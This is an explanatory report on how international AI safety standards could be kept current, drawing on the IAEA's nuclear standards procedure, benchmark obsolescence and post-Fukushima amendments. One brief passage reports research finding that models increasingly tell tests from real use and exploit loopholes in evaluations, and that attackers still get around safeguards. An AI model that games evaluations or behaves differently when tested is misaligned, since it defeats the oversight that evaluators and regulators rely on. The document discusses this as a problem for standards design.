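# Keeping international AI safety standards current when capabilities change within months

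## Why safety standards go out of date, and why AI makes it worse

A safety standard is an agreed text that sets out what a safe practice must or should include, and that people can use to judge a developer, an operator or a regulator. Shipping, medicine and nuclear power all have such standards, and several bodies are now writing them for artificial intelligence. Most international standards are written by consensus, which means the participants try to work through objections until nobody sustains one. Some bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also put the draft to a formal vote of their national members. This process tends to take years. The most capable AI systems change within months, so a standard that was accurate when it was drafted may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses by the time an inspector uses it. The problem is how an international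 body that writes AI safety standards and reviews compliance with them could keep them current without losing the agreement that makes anyone follow them.

### Standards, assessments and peer reviews

A scientific assessment summarises what researchers know and leaves others to decide what to do about it. The main example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so there is nothing in it for a developer to comply with. For example, it reports that attackers still get around the safeguards on leading models, but it sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

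In a peer review mission, experts from other countries visit a state or operator, compare its practice with agreed standards, and report on it. They need a dated edition of the standards to compare against. Suppose one team visits in March and another in September, and the second finds more faults. If both used the same edition, the practice probably got worse (or the second team was stricter), but if the standards changed between visits, the extra faults may only reflect the new text. The operator also needs to know beforehand which edition will apply. Reviewers therefore have some interest in standards that stay fixed, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them current.

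Nuclear safety is a good place to start because one body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), both writes the standards and organises the visits. The IAEA is an intergovernmental agency linked to the United Nations. It was founded in 1957, and its first publication, in December 1958, was a safety standard on handling radioisotopes. By the IAEA's own account, the consensus process behind a standard "takes several years". The agency explains that the standards are generally not binding on states, which apply them at their own discretion. According to IAEA training material, however, they do bind the agency's own activities, and they bind states in operations that the agency assists. There are also binding conventions, which an IAEA brief lists alongside the standards as parts of one legal framework. But much of the standards' influence comes from national regulators who borrow from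 them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, used the IAEA texts to benchmark its own assessment principles, according to its page *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. Because few are obliged to follow the standards, their influence depends heavily on who agreed to them, which is one reason not to rush the agreement.

### Three layers that age at different speeds

It helps to split a standard into principles, requirements on process, and technical details.

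A principle sets an aim or assigns a responsibility. One of the ten principles the IAEA issued in 2006 is that prime responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. That rule would still hold even if reactor designs changed a great deal. An AI counterpart would be that whoever builds a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) must show that it is acceptably safe. Process requirements come next, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, reporting incidents and letting an outsider check the work. Technical details are the numbers, lists and methods that make it possible to check whether those duties have been met. They include thresholds, which are levels of a measure, such as training compute or a test score, above which extra duties apply.

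The IAEA has its own hierarchy of Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements (written with "shall") and Safety Guides (written with "should"). It matches the three layers only loosely, since a "shall" requirement can contain a number. Still, the agency did some similar sorting when it merged three older sets of principles into its *Fundamental Safety Principles* and moved some of them down into the requirements, where it judged that they fitted better.

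Process requirements go out of date more slowly than numerical ones, but advances in AI weaken them too. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Requiring developers to test before release is still sensible, but it provides less assurance than the drafters intended.

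The technical details of a standard go out of date first. Bengio and colleagues also report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including giving the model more computing power while it works out an answer. A threshold that counts only the computation used in initial training misses those gains, so two models on the same side of it can differ in capability more than its drafters expected. Test sets also become outdated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) deals with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Developers strengthen their models against known styles of attack, so the models come to refuse most of the old prompts, and the benchmark becomes worse at separating safe models from unsafe ones. An inspector who used the old prompts would see a model pass and could mistake that for evidence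 that it is safe.

One response would be to leave out the details and keep to principles that last, but then a reviewer has little to check. For protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks for specific controls with measurable properties and rejects a vague duty to "adequately protect" them. It also warns that rigid checklists become obsolete as threats shift. Both points seem right, which means the details that make a standard checkable are also the first to go out of date.

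### Evidence age

How far behind is a given standard? A useful measure is its evidence age: the time between the latest evidence that a text took into account and the day someone relies on it. Let L be the time from the last evidence considered to publication, and T the interval between revisions. On publication day the evidence is already L old. It goes on ageing until the next edition replaces the text, by which point it is L + T old. If people rely on the text evenly throughout, the average wait since publication is half of T, so

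average evidence age = L + T/2.

A hypothetical standards body stops taking evidence 24 months before it publishes and revises its standard every 60 months. Its evidence is 24 months old at publication and 84 months old just before the next revision, for an average of 54 months. A second hypothetical body stops taking evidence 2 months before publishing and revises every 6 months, so its evidence averages 5 months old. If the first body shortened only its revision cycle to 6 months, its average would fall to 27 months. If it shortened only the delay before publication to 2 months, its average would fall to 32.

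| L (months) | T (months) | Age at publication | Age just before replacement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 24 | 84 | 54 |
| 24 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Fixing only one of the delays leaves an average of more than two years. Month for month, L is the better one to attack: a month off L takes a full month off the average, while a month off T takes off half a month. More frequent revision can never bring the average below L. (A body with L = 24 and T = 6 would also need four drafts in progress at any one time, which sounds exhausting.)

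National adoption adds more delay. If a regulator copies each edition into its own rules A months after publication, the average under those rules becomes L + A + T/2. If A is 12 months, the slow body's average rises from 54 months to 66, and the quick body's from 5 to 17.

The formula also leaves out some of the delay, because the AI models that studies test are already old when the studies appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The median age of the tested model was 474 days, or 15.6 months, when the study came out online. With the quick body's 5 months added, its standard would rest on models nearly 21 months old, though this sum is rough because it mixes a median with a mean. The median was 246 days in 2023 and 531 in 2026, but the paper's coverage of the literature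 varied over time, so the trend is less certain than the overall median.

Stricter research methods make the evidence more out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints, which are posted before peer review. A standards body that accepts only the most rigorous studies will therefore rely on evidence about old models. To get newer evidence, it must accept some that has not yet been peer reviewed.

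The models tested in research papers are typically less capable than the best ones available, though the size of the gap is uncertain. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of evaluation, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. Among the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Much of the larger figure may come from not knowing when researchers ran their tests, or researchers careful enough to give a date may also choose better models.

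### How fast the subject moves

An evidence age of 54 months is harmless if little happens in 54 months. In AI a great deal does.

In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 very hard questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November 2026. The scores are not fully comparable, because the newer model had tools and the early scores were low partly by design, since the organisers removed questions that existing models could answer. Even so, the best models went from failing most of the exam to answering most of it in 22 months. The slow body described above takes 24 months to get from its last evidence to publication.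 If it had stopped taking evidence when the exam appeared, its text would still be unpublished after those 22 months and would be based on models that scored 8% at best.

Drafters could try to get around this by writing for the models they expect, but forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which made him more bullish than most. Models reached 94% by September. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast for the same test at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right: 40%, when the actual score was 40.7%. The clear miss in that round was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected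 62% and models reached 82%. So people can sometimes forecast a year ahead, though less reliably for a capability that matters to safety standards, and a drafter with a five-year revision cycle has to forecast much further.

The tests used to measure AI capabilities also go out of date. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that developers widely used to report coding ability. Eighteen months later, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Its staff had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 16% of the whole set, even if every unaudited problem was sound. All the frontier models they examined had also seen some of the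 problems or solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but that test was also quickly becoming less useful. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a climb that began before the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

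An exam score does not measure danger, and Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score on their exam would not alone suggest that a model could do research autonomously. A principle can also remain valid after a test used to apply it wears out. OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks in under five months but still treated accurate measurement of its models as important to decisions about deployment and safety. A standard that required developers to measure coding ability with a sound, current test would have needed no amendment after either withdrawal. One that named SWE-bench Verified and set a pass mark would have needed an amendment in February and, if its drafters had followed OpenAI's advice, another in July. Evidence age likewise shows how long a text has had to go wrong, but whether it has gone wrong depends on the layer.

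### Three remedies

Standards writers know they are slow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls the speed of the technology the main challenge in setting AI standards and describes urgent industry demand for faster work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal bodies cannot shorten their cycle, standards set in practice by large companies' platforms will continue to dominate. It adds that speed is not enough, because a standard written quickly also needs transparent design, repeated validation and visible adoption by regulators and markets. Proposals such as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) ask international standards organisations for regular review. It is harder to settle which parts of a standard to reopen, how often, and who decides.

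There are three remedies to consider. A living document is a text designed to be revised repeatedly, in numbered and dated versions, under a standing procedure. An interim update is a short publication between full editions that reports new evidence without reopening the whole text. A technical annex is a detachable part of a law, treaty or standard that contains details such as thresholds, lists and test methods. A smaller body may change the annex if it was authorized in advance to do so.

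These methods affect different parts of the formula. A living document shortens T for the whole text, but shortens L only if each round of drafting is quick. An interim update gives readers newer evidence but doesn't change the standard, so inspectors still have to apply the old wording. Changing an annex can shorten both T and L, but only for the details, which go out of date fastest.

Besides speed, a remedy has to be judged on whether the new wording binds anyone, whether those affected accept the people who wrote it, and how easily someone could use a routine revision to weaken the text with few people noticing. The SWE-bench episode hints at that last risk, because a developer withdrew a test on which developers are judged, though it published detailed reasons. A standard that allowed this would need a rule about who may retire a test, and would have to keep old versions available so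 that reviewers could see what had changed.

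## How the IAEA writes a safety standard

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a staff manual also known as SPESS B, divides the agency's consensus procedure into fourteen steps and gives a minimum time for each. This breakdown shows which steps make the process take years and where a body writing AI standards could save time.

### Who writes the text and who approves it

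The top level of the IAEA's safety standards is a single text, the Safety Fundamentals, which set out ten principles in 2006. Below it are the Safety Requirements, some of which apply to every kind of facility and activity and others to only one kind, such as nuclear power plants. Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the Requirements, though a state or operator may meet them by other means. The series had 134 texts in March 2024, about 20% of them under revision, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* by Delattre (2024), who headed the IAEA section that develops the standards.

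The IAEA's own staff, called the Secretariat, does most of the work. A technical officer writes the proposal, brings in outside experts to help draft the standard, and keeps a table showing how each comment was handled. An internal Coordination Committee checks that the text fits with the agency's other publications.

Five review committees, covering nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport and emergencies, examine the proposal and then the draft. A sixth committee, for nuclear security, joins in when a safety text touches on that subject. The Commission on Safety Standards, which sits above the committees and includes senior officials from national regulators, decides whether a project may start and, years later, whether to endorse the result. Governments comment on the draft between those two decisions. The Board of Governors, made up of a selection of member states, gives final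 approval to Fundamentals and Requirements. The Director General can approve a Safety Guide without the Board.

### The fourteen steps

| Step | Purpose | Minimum time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a proposal showing why the series needs a new or revised text | 1 |
| 2 | Check the proposal inside the Secretariat | 0.5 |
| 3 | Have the review committees confirm the need and the scope | 3 |
| 4 | Get the Commission's approval to start | 2.5 |
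| 5 | Draft the text | 2 to 12 |
| 6 | Check the draft's quality and consistency inside the Secretariat | 1 |
| 7 | Have the committees check the draft and clear it for consultation | 3 |
| 8 | Collect comments from member states | 5 to 7 |
| 9 | Work those comments into the draft | 1 |
| 10 | Check the draft inside the Secretariat again, line by line | 2 |
| 11 | Have the committees confirm that the draft deals with the comments | 2 |
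| 12 | Edit the text and get the Commission's endorsement | 4 |
| 13 | Get the Board's approval (Fundamentals and Requirements only) | 3.5 |
| 14 | Publish | 1 |

With the shortest times for drafting and comments, a Safety Requirements text takes

1 + 0.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 3.5 + 1 = 31.5 months.

Twelve months of drafting and seven for comments raise the total to 43.5. A Safety Guide skips the Board and needs 3.5 months less, which gives 28 to 40. The low ends are a little flattering, because the two-month drafting time is for an addendum, a short addition to an existing standard. (The manual also splits the four months of step 12 into 2 and 2.5, so every total may be half a month too low.)

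These totals add up the stated minimums and exclude any waiting. Drafts are due two months before a committee meets, and the Commission meets only twice a year, so a draft that narrowly misses the Commission's deadline can be delayed by about six months. If a committee or the Commission rejects a draft, the technical officer has to revise and resubmit it, or the project ends.

### How long projects take in practice

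The IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, an article about a 2014 Commission meeting, puts the time from first proposal to the Commission's endorsement at up to five years. The manual's minimum times for this period, steps 1 to 12, total 27 to 39 months. For a Requirements text, the Board's approval and publication then take at least another 4.5 months.

The IAEA recently finished a new edition of its regulations for transporting radioactive material. It opened its review of the old edition on 5 November 2021 and published the new one in December 2025, 49 months later, according to *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body that took part. The committees had finished with the draft by 5 March 2025, when a notice in WNTI's *IAEA Safety Standards* (2025) described it as ready for step 12. The last three steps therefore took about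 nine months, close to the manual's 8.5.

The schedule for the next reactor design requirements is longer. According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for that project, the Coordination Committee approved the proposal in July 2025, and the new edition should appear in the second quarter of 2031, nearly six years later. By then the 2016 edition it replaces will be about 15 years old. The agency expects to need about 400 weeks of experts' time: ten week-long meetings of up to 20 people, plus a week's work per person between meetings.

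Most of the extra time in that schedule is for drafting and consultation. It allows about two years for drafting, twice the manual's upper figure, and about a year for member states' comments, compared with five to seven months in the manual. After that, the project should take close to the minimum time, with about 15 months between handling the comments and publication.

Two Safety Guides show similar delays. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for a guide on demonstrating the safety of innovative reactor technology dates from spring 2022. Three years later the draft had reached consultation with member states, according to *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a list from the German nuclear safety organisation GRS. In March 2026 the IAEA's own list had it at step 9, so even if the remaining steps take the minimum time, it could not appear before about the end of 2026.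 Another guide, on how safety and security measures affect each other, has moved more slowly. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for it is dated July 2022, and the agency was still drafting the text in March 2026. Six committees have to review this guide, which may have contributed to the delay.

The later steps can go faster. A revised guide on licensing nuclear installations was out for comment in March 2025. It had reached step 10 by August, according to the cover of the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025). Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), lists it among the texts before the Commission at its first meeting of 2026. These projects are few, but they suggest that faster drafting would save more time than fewer approvals.

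### When the text closes to new evidence

Cutting a month from the late stages of the procedure does more to keep the text current than cutting a month from drafting. The experts can add new findings while they are drafting, but this becomes much harder once member states have commented.

Under the manual, states should send all their comments at step 8. At step 11, committee members should only discuss how the draft deals with those comments, and at step 12 the IAEA does not expect new technical comments from the Commission. Steps 9 to 14 take at least 13.5 months, so a Safety Requirements text is largely closed to new technical points for more than a year before publication, and a Safety Guide for at least 10 months.

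For most findings the wait is longer. At the end of step 7, at least 18.5 months before a Requirements text is published, the committees clear the draft that governments will read. The drafters finish their first full version at least 22.5 months before publication. If a finding comes out just after that first draft and no reviewer or government raises it, the published standard may be nearly two years behind it. In the evidence-age formula, L is at least 13.5 months and often closer to 22.5.

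The technical officer should still consider late comments from states "as far as practicable", and the later limits are expectations rather than prohibitions. A draft could presumably be reopened after a serious enough discovery, but somebody would have to push for it.

Even the consultation in step 8, which takes five to seven months, could be too long for an AI standard. OpenAI's recommendation of the SWE-bench Pro test didn't last that long. Drafters who had named that test in a consultation draft could still have changed it at step 9, but only if a government had noticed that the recommendation had ended and commented in time.

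Old rules also remain in use after new ones are published. The 2025 transport regulations revise the limits for many individual radionuclides, with a ten-year transition period. Some packages that follow the 1985 edition may stay in use until the end of 2035, when that edition will be 50 years old. This gives industry time to replace equipment.

### What the time buys

Translation takes part of the time. The notice asking states for comments goes out in six languages, and the IAEA allows two months to translate a Requirements text before the Board considers it. Each government also has 120 days to consult regulators, operators and others at home and combine their answers into one set of comments. A country with a large nuclear industry could probably do this faster, but a regulator with a handful of staff may need all 120 days. Without that time, the standard would mostly reflect the views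 of countries that already have the experts. The same would apply to AI, where only a few countries have companies that build frontier models.

The repeated reviews also keep the standards from contradicting one another. Until 1995 the IAEA had different procedures for different fields, which, according to Delattre's slides, caused a "lack of compatibility" between some of the older texts. The agency then set up a common procedure, with advisory bodies that work under similar terms. Where safety and security overlap, committee members now check the two sets of measures against each other. A locked door, for example, can keep intruders out but slow an evacuation. Similarly, tight security around AI model weights can make outside testing harder.

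A slow negotiation can produce rules that former opponents will accept. Pierre Malésys, a consultant who represented the transport institute, recalls in WNTI's account that most proposals for the 2025 edition went through a huge number of discussions. In February 1994 he gave a talk about a type of radioactive waste that was difficult to ship under the rules. The 2025 edition, 31 years later, deals with it in a very different way from what the institute first proposed. He attributes part of the success to adapting the proposal in response to other people's objections.

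He also reports, with some pride, that the final text contains no proposal from states or international organisations that the institute thought inappropriate. That is one side's account, and the institute may simply have had good technical arguments. But a long consensus procedure gives any well-staffed participant many chances to stop a change, including one that would improve safety. The procedure also makes it hard to weaken a text without anyone noticing. The 2025 edition relaxed some limits, including one on how far radiation at a package's surface may rise after certain tests, but only after the draft had passed several committees and a consultation open to every member state.

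The strongest argument for a slow procedure is that many states, as the IAEA notes, write the standards into their own regulations, so each revision makes work for every regulator that has copied the old wording. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reports that an IAEA review team called for better processes to bring China's rules and guides into line with the latest standards. If the agency changed its Requirements every year, many countries would never catch up, and neighbours could be enforcing different editions. A stable, slightly outdated text may protect people better than a current one that few countries have had time to put into law.

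For most of the IAEA's history, reactors changed slowly, so a safety standard five or ten years behind the latest designs could still describe most of the reactors in operation. The 2016 design requirements draw on long experience with water-cooled reactors, and a plant can run for decades. Newer rules would also have had a limited effect on existing plants. In its proposal for the next edition, the IAEA acknowledges that it may not be practicable to apply every new requirement to existing plants, and suggests comparing those plants with the current standards during periodic safety reviews.

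The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts nearly 70 designs for small modular reactors in progress around the world. Some advanced designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water as a coolant. The 2016 edition of the IAEA's reactor design standard covers such reactors only "with judgement", which leaves designers and regulators to work out which requirements apply. The IAEA published a study of the gaps in 2023, and the text meant to fill them for reactor design is due in 2031, eight years later.

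The new edition should still keep much of the old one. The IAEA expects Requirements 1 to 42, which cover safety management and general design, to remain mostly independent of reactor type. Most of the changes should be to Requirements 43 to 82, which cover specific plant systems. Here too, the details are going out of date first, although they have lasted years longer than an AI benchmark does.

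### The 2025 long-term plan

In May 2025 the Commission adopted a long-term plan for the whole series. The Swiss regulator ENSI, whose director chairs the Commission, reports in its notice *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted* (2025) that all 26 member countries agreed to the plan. The plan (IAEA, 2025) keeps the three levels and aims for stability, particularly in the upper two, because states may write parts of them into national regulations. The Commission also wants the 2006 principles reviewed, though it expects them to remain stable.

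Under the plan, technical requirements should be "technology inclusive" where possible, meaning worded to apply to many types of reactor. For example, a requirement to remove heat from the core can apply to any reactor, but a limit on the chemistry of cooling water applies only to water-cooled ones. The plan still allows rules for particular technologies where needed.

Before the IAEA starts a Safety Guide on an emerging topic, people must understand the topic well enough. If they do not, the agency should consider other publications, such as Safety Reports, which are not standards. ENSI mentions artificial intelligence as an example of a rapidly evolving area where the IAEA should use those other series more. Requiring this maturity is sensible in nuclear safety, because a recommendation based on little experience may be wrong and would then take years to remove. For frontier models, the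 same condition could delay a standard indefinitely, because developers have usually released a new generation by the time researchers understand the previous one well. The plan also does not define how mature a topic must be.

Another part of the plan would carry over to AI more easily. Under it, the IAEA should decide whether to revise a standard based on how much the change matters for safety or how quickly the field is developing, not on the age of the text. The IAEA can then keep a sound principle for 20 years and replace a bad number after two. But somebody has to decide that a development is significant, and without a deadline they may never do so.

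The Commission seems to have noticed this. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator, reports that the Commission also agreed at its December 2025 meeting to review the standards every five years. The two rules are compatible, because a review can end in a decision to leave the text unchanged, which the plan requires the agency to record. It is less clear whether the IAEA has the staff for these reviews. Reviewing 134 texts every five years means about 27 reviews a year. If only a third of them led to a revision, the agency would have to publish nine revised standards a year, plus any new ones. In 2024 it published eight Specific Safety Guides.

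The plan is less helpful on speed. The Commission wants a procedure that can adapt in good time to new findings, but it also proposes giving each text time in proportion to the topic's novelty, complexity and importance for safety. New and important topics would take longest. For AI, this would delay the most urgent standards, though it may be right when a mistake would end up in the design of a plant that runs for decades.

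### Proposals for a shorter procedure

The 2020 version of the manual still seems to be the current one. The long-term plan called for a review of it, and according to Rostechnadzor the Commission backed several changes in December 2025, including one stage of document review instead of two, combined approvals, a comment period of 60 days instead of 120, and the use of AI to process documents. WNTI's *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved* records that the transport committee discussed the procedure's efficiency a month earlier. The Commission discussed the long-term plan again at its first meeting of 2026, but CSN's summary of that meeting does not mention a new manual. In September 2026 the EU told the IAEA's Board that it was still "looking forward to" the plan's implementation (*EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026).

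Halving the comment period would save about two months. If having one review stage means dropping one internal check and the committee review that follows it, that would save another four months, whether the steps dropped are 6 and 7 or 10 and 11. Together, these changes would reduce the minimum time for a Requirements text to between 25.5 and 37.5 months. Neither would shorten the drafting, where several of the projects above lost most of their time.

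It also matters which round of review the IAEA drops. Without steps 6 and 7, the text would still close to new technical comments 13.5 months before publication. Without steps 10 and 11, that would fall to 9.5 months, keeping the text more current. But the committees use step 11 to check that the Secretariat has dealt properly with governments' comments. Without that check, a government whose objection had disappeared from the draft would have to rely on the Commission or the Board to notice.

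The shorter comment period would probably be hardest on small regulators, including those in countries that are just starting to use nuclear power. The IAEA's head of nuclear safety and security told the Commission in December 2025 that the standards are particularly valuable to such countries, according to CSN (2025).

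## How the IAEA moves faster when it has to

The proposals for a shorter procedure are recent, but the IAEA has had to put new knowledge into use quickly before. After the Fukushima accident, it amended five standards together. It has also published reports that do not count as standards, left technical detail to engineering bodies, and put its transport regulations on a regular review cycle.

### Amendments after Fukushima

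In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The IAEA was already preparing a new standard for reactor design. According to slides by Gasparini, an IAEA consultant, the agency published the text on 20 February 2012, eleven months after the accident, with a note that it reflected experience up to 2010. Holding the text back would have left an even older edition in force.

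In an Action Plan adopted in September 2011, the Board told the agency to review its standards using the existing procedure "in a more efficient manner". The staff first reviewed them using what was known by that month, including two reports from the Japanese government and the findings of the IAEA's own mission to Japan. In March 2012 the Commission agreed to start amending five Safety Requirements together, according to the IAEA's *Document Outline* (2012). These covered national regulation, site evaluation, reactor design, plant operation and safety assessment.

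The outline also set a timetable, which soon slipped. The actual dates come from the IAEA's draft of the amendments (2013), *Introduction of the Amendment of IAEA Safety Requirements* by four Korean nuclear safety experts (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2015), and the IAEA's final progress report on the Action Plan (2015).

| Stage | Planned in April 2012 | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft goes to states for comment | December 2012 | July 2013 | 7 months |
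| Committees approve the final draft | June–July 2013 | June–July 2014 | 12 months |
| Commission endorses it | October 2013 | November 2014 | 13 months |
| Board approves it | December 2013 | March 2015 | 15 months |
| Publication | Early 2014 | 2016 | At least 21 months |

The Board approved the changes four years after the accident, and readers got them nearly a year later at the earliest. An IAEA (2015) slide from the month of the Board's decision says the ordinary process takes three to five years from start to publication. The amendments took at least 44 months from April 2012, so they were no faster than an ordinary standard.

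The agency had chosen to make the changes "through addenda". Under the IAEA's 2020 manual, an addendum needs only two months of drafting, but it then goes through the same committees, consultation and Board approval as a new standard. An addendum to a Safety Requirements text therefore takes at least 31.5 months, compared with 41.5 for a revision that spends a full year on drafting. Addenda also reduce the work, because reviewers look only at the changed passages and one addendum can amend several standards. The 2012 timetable was shorter, at about two years, partly because the staff planned to draft before the Commission had formally approved the project.

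Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since the IAEA expected from the start that its list of changes would grow as investigators learned more. But that does not explain why the last stage, publishing the text after the Board had approved it, took at least nine months when the manual allows one.

The changes were modest. A task force checked 450 overarching requirements and found no gaps in them. It proposed strengthening 20 of the more detailed requirements beneath them and adding 31 new ones. The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) describes the result as "just a small set of amendments". The IAEA set up the task force to judge its own standards, which is a reason for some caution, although committees and governments then reviewed the proposals.

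Many of the new details came straight from the accident. Designers must now consider a hazard that strikes several reactors on one site at the same time. They must also leave enough margin to avoid a "cliff edge", where a small change in conditions causes a sudden large failure. (A flood slightly higher than a sea wall, for example, might disable every backup generator behind it.)

Two other amendments, which Ahn and colleagues quote, may be more useful as models for AI. One requires operators to follow progress in science and technology and make practicable safety improvements. The other requires a new review of each site's hazards, typically every ten years, and sooner if there is evidence of a significant change, such as a major accident. Under both rules, operators have to keep up with new evidence even when the standard's wording stays the same. An AI standard could require a developer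 to repeat its risk assessment whenever a new way of getting around safeguards appears.

Nuclear plant operators also acted before the new text was ready. According to the IAEA, by 2015 every member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty, that had nuclear power plants had reported on how those plants would cope with extreme events. Countries also reported adding equipment such as mobile generators and pumps. The delay in updating the standards therefore probably reduced safety less than the dates suggest. The standards recorded lessons that many operators had already acted on, and made them available to countries that would build their first reactors later.

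Switzerland proposed a treaty amendment on how to design and build nuclear plants, and 71 parties met in February 2015 to consider it. They could not reach consensus, so they adopted a declaration with the same objective instead. A month later the Board approved the amended standards, which are easier to change than the treaty but, for most purposes, don't bind states.

The Safety Guides took longer. In 2015 the agency was revising nine of them after the accident. A status list from the IAEA (2020) shows that three of the nine, on fuel handling, spent fuel storage and earthquake-resistant design, were still under revision in July 2020, more than nine years after the tsunami.

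The same list shows the agency revising guides in batches. One project covered seven guides on operating nuclear power plants, and another covered eight on research reactors. Batches keep related texts consistent and spare the committees from discussing the same point repeatedly. But the manual allows longer periods for reviewing a batch, and one disputed guide could hold up the rest, so batching mainly saves work. The list also marks some guides as "partially revised" by a different guide. Anyone who opens only the older document could follow advice that the IAEA has already replaced.

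The nuclear lessons were still useful after a delay of four or five years because many of the same plants were still running. If a standards body took that long to respond to an AI incident, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model by then.

### Reports that are not standards

The fourteen steps don't apply to Safety Reports, which the agency's long-term plan favours for subjects not yet mature enough for a standard. New types of reactor are the best example so far.

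According to the IAEA, more than 150 experts from thirty countries compared small modular and non-water-cooled reactors with the existing fleet, identified what was new about each technology, and assessed whether the safety standards still fitted. The IAEA (2023) published their findings as the 277-page Safety Report No. 123. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA publication assesses applicability of current safety standards to innovative technologies*, the report covers more than 90 standards. That is about two thirds of the series. The agency needs nearly six years to revise the reactor design standard alone.

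The report is, in effect, an interim update. It could cover so much because it only had to identify the gaps, and governments did not have to agree on how to fill them. A regulator that receives an application for a molten salt reactor can look up which requirements fit badly, but it still has to decide what to ask for instead. Two regulators may decide differently, and a designer can ignore the report without breaking any standard.

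The IAEA sometimes gets a report of this kind into a standard fairly quickly. In 2015 it published one on the instruments that monitor a reactor during an accident. A Safety Guide on control systems was then awaiting publication, and the agency rewrote the guide's sections on accident monitoring to reflect the report's main points. The guide came out in May 2016, according to *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide for Design of Instrumentation* (Johnson and Duchac, 2017). The Commission had already approved it in November 2014, so the IAEA can reopen a text very late if it has a good enough reason. However, the guide was still unpublished only because the agency had held it back for the Fukushima amendments, which delayed it by a year and a half.

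Lower-status publications can also affect what an existing standard means. The 2012 design standard introduced terms that some readers found unclear, and in 2015 the IAEA was finishing a technical document to help clarify them. One was "practical elimination", which describes how designers should treat accidents that could cause a large or early release of radiation. Depending on how strictly the term is interpreted, the requirement could force expensive design changes or become much weaker. Governments approve the requirement through the full procedure, but they have less control over a document that explains it. An AI standards body that published its own interpretations would need to review them openly in some way, because an interpretation could weaken a standard without changing its text.

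### Leaving the detail to engineers

SSG-39, the guide published in May 2016, covers the sensors, computers and displays that control a nuclear plant. It replaced two older guides, one of which, NS-G-1.1, gave detailed advice on safety software. When the IAEA published NS-G-1.1 in 2000, most digital systems in nuclear plants used general-purpose processors or programmable controllers. The industry later also adopted chips that engineers configure after manufacture, and small industrial devices with built-in software. These raised questions that NS-G-1.1 had not dealt with.

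The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) were covering the new topics faster than the IAEA could. When the IAEA began work on the replacement in 2009, it decided to stop competing with them and limit the new guide to basic software advice that was unlikely to change. For details, readers go to the IEC and IEEE standards, which an annex lists by section.

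This gave the IAEA a text that should last longer. The engineering bodies can deal with a new type of chip without the IAEA reopening its guide, and manufacturers have fewer conflicting rules to follow. But the guide was still slow to write. Johnson and Duchac say it took eight years, although by their own dates it was closer to seven. The first circulated draft drew more than 1,100 comments. A later eight-month consultation with member states produced another 386, of which the drafters accepted 159.

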